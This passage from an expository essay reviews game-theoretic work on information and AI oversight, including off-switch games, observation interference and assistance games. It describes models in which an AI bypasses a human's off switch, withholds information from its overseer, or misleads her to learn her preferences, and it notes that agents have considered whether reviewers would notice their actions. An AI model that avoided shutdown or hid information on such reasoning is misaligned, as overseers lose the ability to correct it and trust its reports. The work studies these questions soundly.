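If the AI committed to silence before it learned the defender's type, the attacker would go back to minor attacks and the defender would get 2. An AI that could commit to any rule could get her more. For example, it could send one public signal for 80% of strong defenders and 40% of weak ones, and a different signal for the rest. The attacker would be willing to stay away after the first signal and make a minor attack after the second, giving the defender an average payoff of 2.6. This assumes, as in Bayesian persuasion, that the attacker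 does what the AI prefers when he is indifferent.

A commitment to ignorance works only if the attacker can see that it is real. The most dependable way to ensure this is probably to keep the AI from getting the information in the first place. Rules can also help. Prat mentions that many open-government laws exempt documents written before a decision, and that the Council of the European Union met behind closed doors. But an overseer who commits to ignorance also gives up what she would have learned about faults and sabotage, so she should commit only if preventing the response matters more than that loss.

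The harm in both games arises because the attacker and defender share some preferences about outcomes. In the first game, for example, both do better if she declines and he chooses R than if she declines and he chooses L. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, private information can't hurt the defender in this way. She can ignore it and play whatever strategy guaranteed her the old payoff, no matter how the attacker responds.

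In a zero-sum game, advice that both players hear may be useless to the defender. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if they choose the same place. Without advice, each gets half of the treasure on average. If only the defender learns where it is, she gets three quarters on average, because the attacker searches the wrong place half of the time. If both learn where it is, they split it, so she gets half, the same as without advice.

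### An AI that shares the overseer's aims

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a human and an AI want the same outcome. The AI can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human approve or stop the action. The human knows what she wants and everything the AI knows, but the AI is unsure what she wants. If the action could turn out good or bad, the AI does best to wait for her decision.

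*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models an AI that knows things the human doesn't. In its main example, the AI has some code that may delete files on the human's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code was written for 1.0 (legacy) or 2.0 (modern). All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff to both of them if the code runs. If it doesn't, they get 0.

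| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, she learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it would earn −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, running it would earn 2 on average, so she approves it. The average payoff overall is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The human and the AI can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks her only when the code is modern. When it asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she stops it on version 1.0 and approves it on version 2.0. They now earn (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well. Even an AI that fully shares a rational human's aims may therefore sometimes bypass her off switch.

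If the AI could tell her in a self-report which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and they would earn 2, the maximum possible. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to report everything it has observed can always wait without any loss. They also construct games in which the AI has too few possible messages to do this, and allowing it one more changes its best strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

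### A better-informed human and an AI that asks less

A version of Good's theorem holds for payoffs in these games. Garber and colleagues use a 2010 theorem by Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya to show that giving either player more informative observations never lowers the payoff from the best pair of strategies. "More informative" means the same as in Blackwell's theorem, except that the noise in a garbling also must not tell one player what the other has seen.

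The effect on deference is less predictable. In a variant of the file example, the operating system has three equally likely versions and the code has two equally likely types.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best to wait for her decision every time. She approves the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for a payoff of 6/6 = 1. If she can see the full number, the AI does best to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B. She then stops type B on version 1.0 and approves it on the other two versions, for a payoff of 8/6, or 4/3. The AI consults her in half as many cases when she has this extra information.

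The AI asks less, and only about type B, so that the overseer knows from its request which type of code she is looking at. If it asked about both types, she couldn't tell them apart, and on version 1.0 she would have to stop type A code that is worth running.

An overseer might still object, because the higher payoff comes with less control. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person wants, which makes it concerning if an AI avoids shutdown to maximise that function. In this example, she wouldn't lose much by insisting that the AI defer to her. If it always waited and she saw the full version number, their payoff would be 7/6, compared with 1 when she knew less. An overseer who doubted that the AI shared her aims might well prefer 7/6 with the final say to 4/3 without it.

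These results assume the human draws the right conclusion from the AI's choice to ask. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who bases her decisions only on what she has seen herself, which they regard as a more realistic model of human reasoning. They prove that more information can then lower the joint payoff. A change to the payoffs above, with invented numbers, shows how.

| | Type A | Type B |
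|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | −6 | 1 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Type B is now safe on every version, so the AI runs it without asking the human and checks with her only about type A. If she sees just the first digit, she estimates that code on version 1.0 or 1.1 is worth −1 on average and stops it. This is the right decision for type A, and they earn 10/6. If she sees the full number, she estimates that code on version 1.1 is worth 0.5 on average and approves it. But the code she is asked about is always type A, which loses 2 on that version, so they earn 8/6. A human who realised that a request meant the code was type A would have stopped it, and they would still have earned 10/6.

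### Hiding information to help

If more information can make an overseer's decisions worse, an AI that shares her aims has a reason to keep some of it from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study when an AI would do so. In an assistance game, an AI and a human share a goal, but only the human knows exactly what it is.

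Such an AI often does best by revealing more. In one example, it tries to install software on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, she wouldn't run it and they would get 0. The AI therefore switches logging on, which shows her when the installation fails, and they get 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human approval, which can reward a model for hiding error messages.

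The AI may have a reason to hide something from the overseer when it knows something she doesn't. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. Only the AI knows which versions are compatible with the rest of her system, and it can tell her only by removing versions from the list. If four are available and only one is compatible, she would pick the right one a quarter of the time by choosing at random from the full list, and every time if the AI removed the other three.

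This looks like a counterexample to Good's theorem, because the AI has taken away free information and she has benefited. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing the act of removing versions from the AI's policy for removing them. The act alone interferes with her observations, since she would have learned more about what was available from the full list. But the AI's policy is to remove exactly the incompatible versions. If she knows this policy, she can also learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list.

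They prove that a human and an AI with a shared goal always have an optimal pair of strategies in which the AI's policy, taken as a whole, doesn't interfere. The proof mainly uses the easy half of Blackwell's theorem. If the AI switches to a more informative policy with the same effects on the world, the human can add the missing noise herself, so neither does worse. So more information is again harmless, as long as we count what the AI's choices reveal as information.

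The AI also never needs to hide anything, even in a single action, if it has no private information or can tell the overseer everything it knows. Emmons and colleagues doubt that it could always tell her everything in practice, since messages take time to read and the two may not understand each other.

Sometimes the AI lacks information that the overseer has. In another example, the AI will later choose between two kinds of computer for her, one built for graphics chips and one for ordinary processors, and it doesn't know which she prefers. If her present options are both of one kind, her choice between them won't reveal her preference. The AI could make one option look like the other kind and see which she picks. That would be real interference, and it would help only because she picks what looks best at the moment and never chooses in order to signal her preference. If she could state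 her preference, the AI would have no reason to mislead her.

### When a short summary beats the full text

People also make mistakes, and Emmons and colleagues show that this can give a helpful AI a reason to hide information even if it knows nothing that the person it is helping doesn't. They use a standard model of error, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of *β* times its expected payoff. Mistakes are rarer when *β* is higher or when the options' expected payoffs differ more.

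In their example, she has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The AI can show her the full manual page, which gives the right setting and its value, or a short page that gives only the right setting. A perfectly rational person would earn 4 on average with either page. The table shows what happens if *β* = 1.

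| | Chance that she chooses wrongly | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short page (right setting worth 4 on average) | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| Full page, right setting worth 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| Full page, right setting worth 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Full page, average of the two cases | 13.5% | 3.86 |

The full page shows her when the choice hardly matters, and she is careless only in those cases. She makes about seven times as many mistakes, but most of them reduce her payoff by only 1, so her average payoff falls by less than 2%.

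The benefit of hiding depends on how error-prone she is. At *β* = 0.5, the same formula gives 3.71 for the full page and 3.52 for the short one, because she then makes many serious mistakes with the short page, while the full page lets her see when a mistake would be serious. An AI that shortened its reports for her benefit would therefore need a fairly good model of her errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every level of error there is some game in which hiding helps, but not that such games are common.

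In a simulated game where a human chose among five products, the AI's best policy was to hide the most information when she chose almost at random, since it was then effectively making the choice for her. As she became more rational, hiding deprived her of more information that she could have used.

In practice, the overseer may not be able to tell a helpful omission from a harmful one. Her probabilities stay accurate on average if she knows the AI's policy, whatever it hides. But without that knowledge, a log shortened to save her effort may look just like one shortened to get the AI's work released. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they have left something out and let users see it.

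### Which games are safe, and how far oversight resembles them

Emmons and colleagues cite earlier results for games with several players. Bassan and colleagues (2003) identified a class of games in which extra information improves every equilibrium for all players. This class includes games in which everyone has the same payoff. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya extended the analysis to other definitions of equilibrium. Both results cover only games in which the players act once and at the same time. Emmons and colleagues' theorem about whole policies covers longer shared-payoff games, but it doesn't guarantee that a human and an AI will find the good pair of strategies it shows to exist.

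Some oversight comes close to the safe cases. Monitoring doesn't change the quality of a piece of work if the work is already finished, nobody will train the model further on the monitor's result, and neither the model's developer nor an attacker can adapt to the monitor. An overseer can get closer to this situation by keeping the monitor's details confidential, though secrecy would also remove any deterrent effect.

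In most ongoing oversight, the AI or others can respond to what the overseer learns. Developers use what monitors find to change their models, and some AI agents have considered whether a reviewer would notice what they did. The AI's aims may also differ from the overseer's in ways she doesn't know, so she can't rely on shared aims to expect that more information will help her. She has to ask who will find out that she has the information and what they would do differently as a result.

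Shared aims alone aren't enough either. The off-switch games have no penalty for asking the human, and Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the original results depend on this. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* adds a penalty. In its main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is failing, which happens 30% of the time and which only the robot's sensors can detect. The human operator therefore expects an average payoff of 49, and if she judges by that figure, she will approve the plan even when the robot asks her about it. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects her approval goes ahead without asking, and the stack collapses if the bracket is failing.

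Nobody in this example wants the accident, and the robot has information that it is coming. The accident happens because the operator doesn't treat the robot's question as evidence. If she understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would stop it. The paper finds that she can learn this over repeated rounds, either from how earlier jobs turned out or from the pattern of the robot's requests, but this helps little when a hazard can cause its worst harm the first time.
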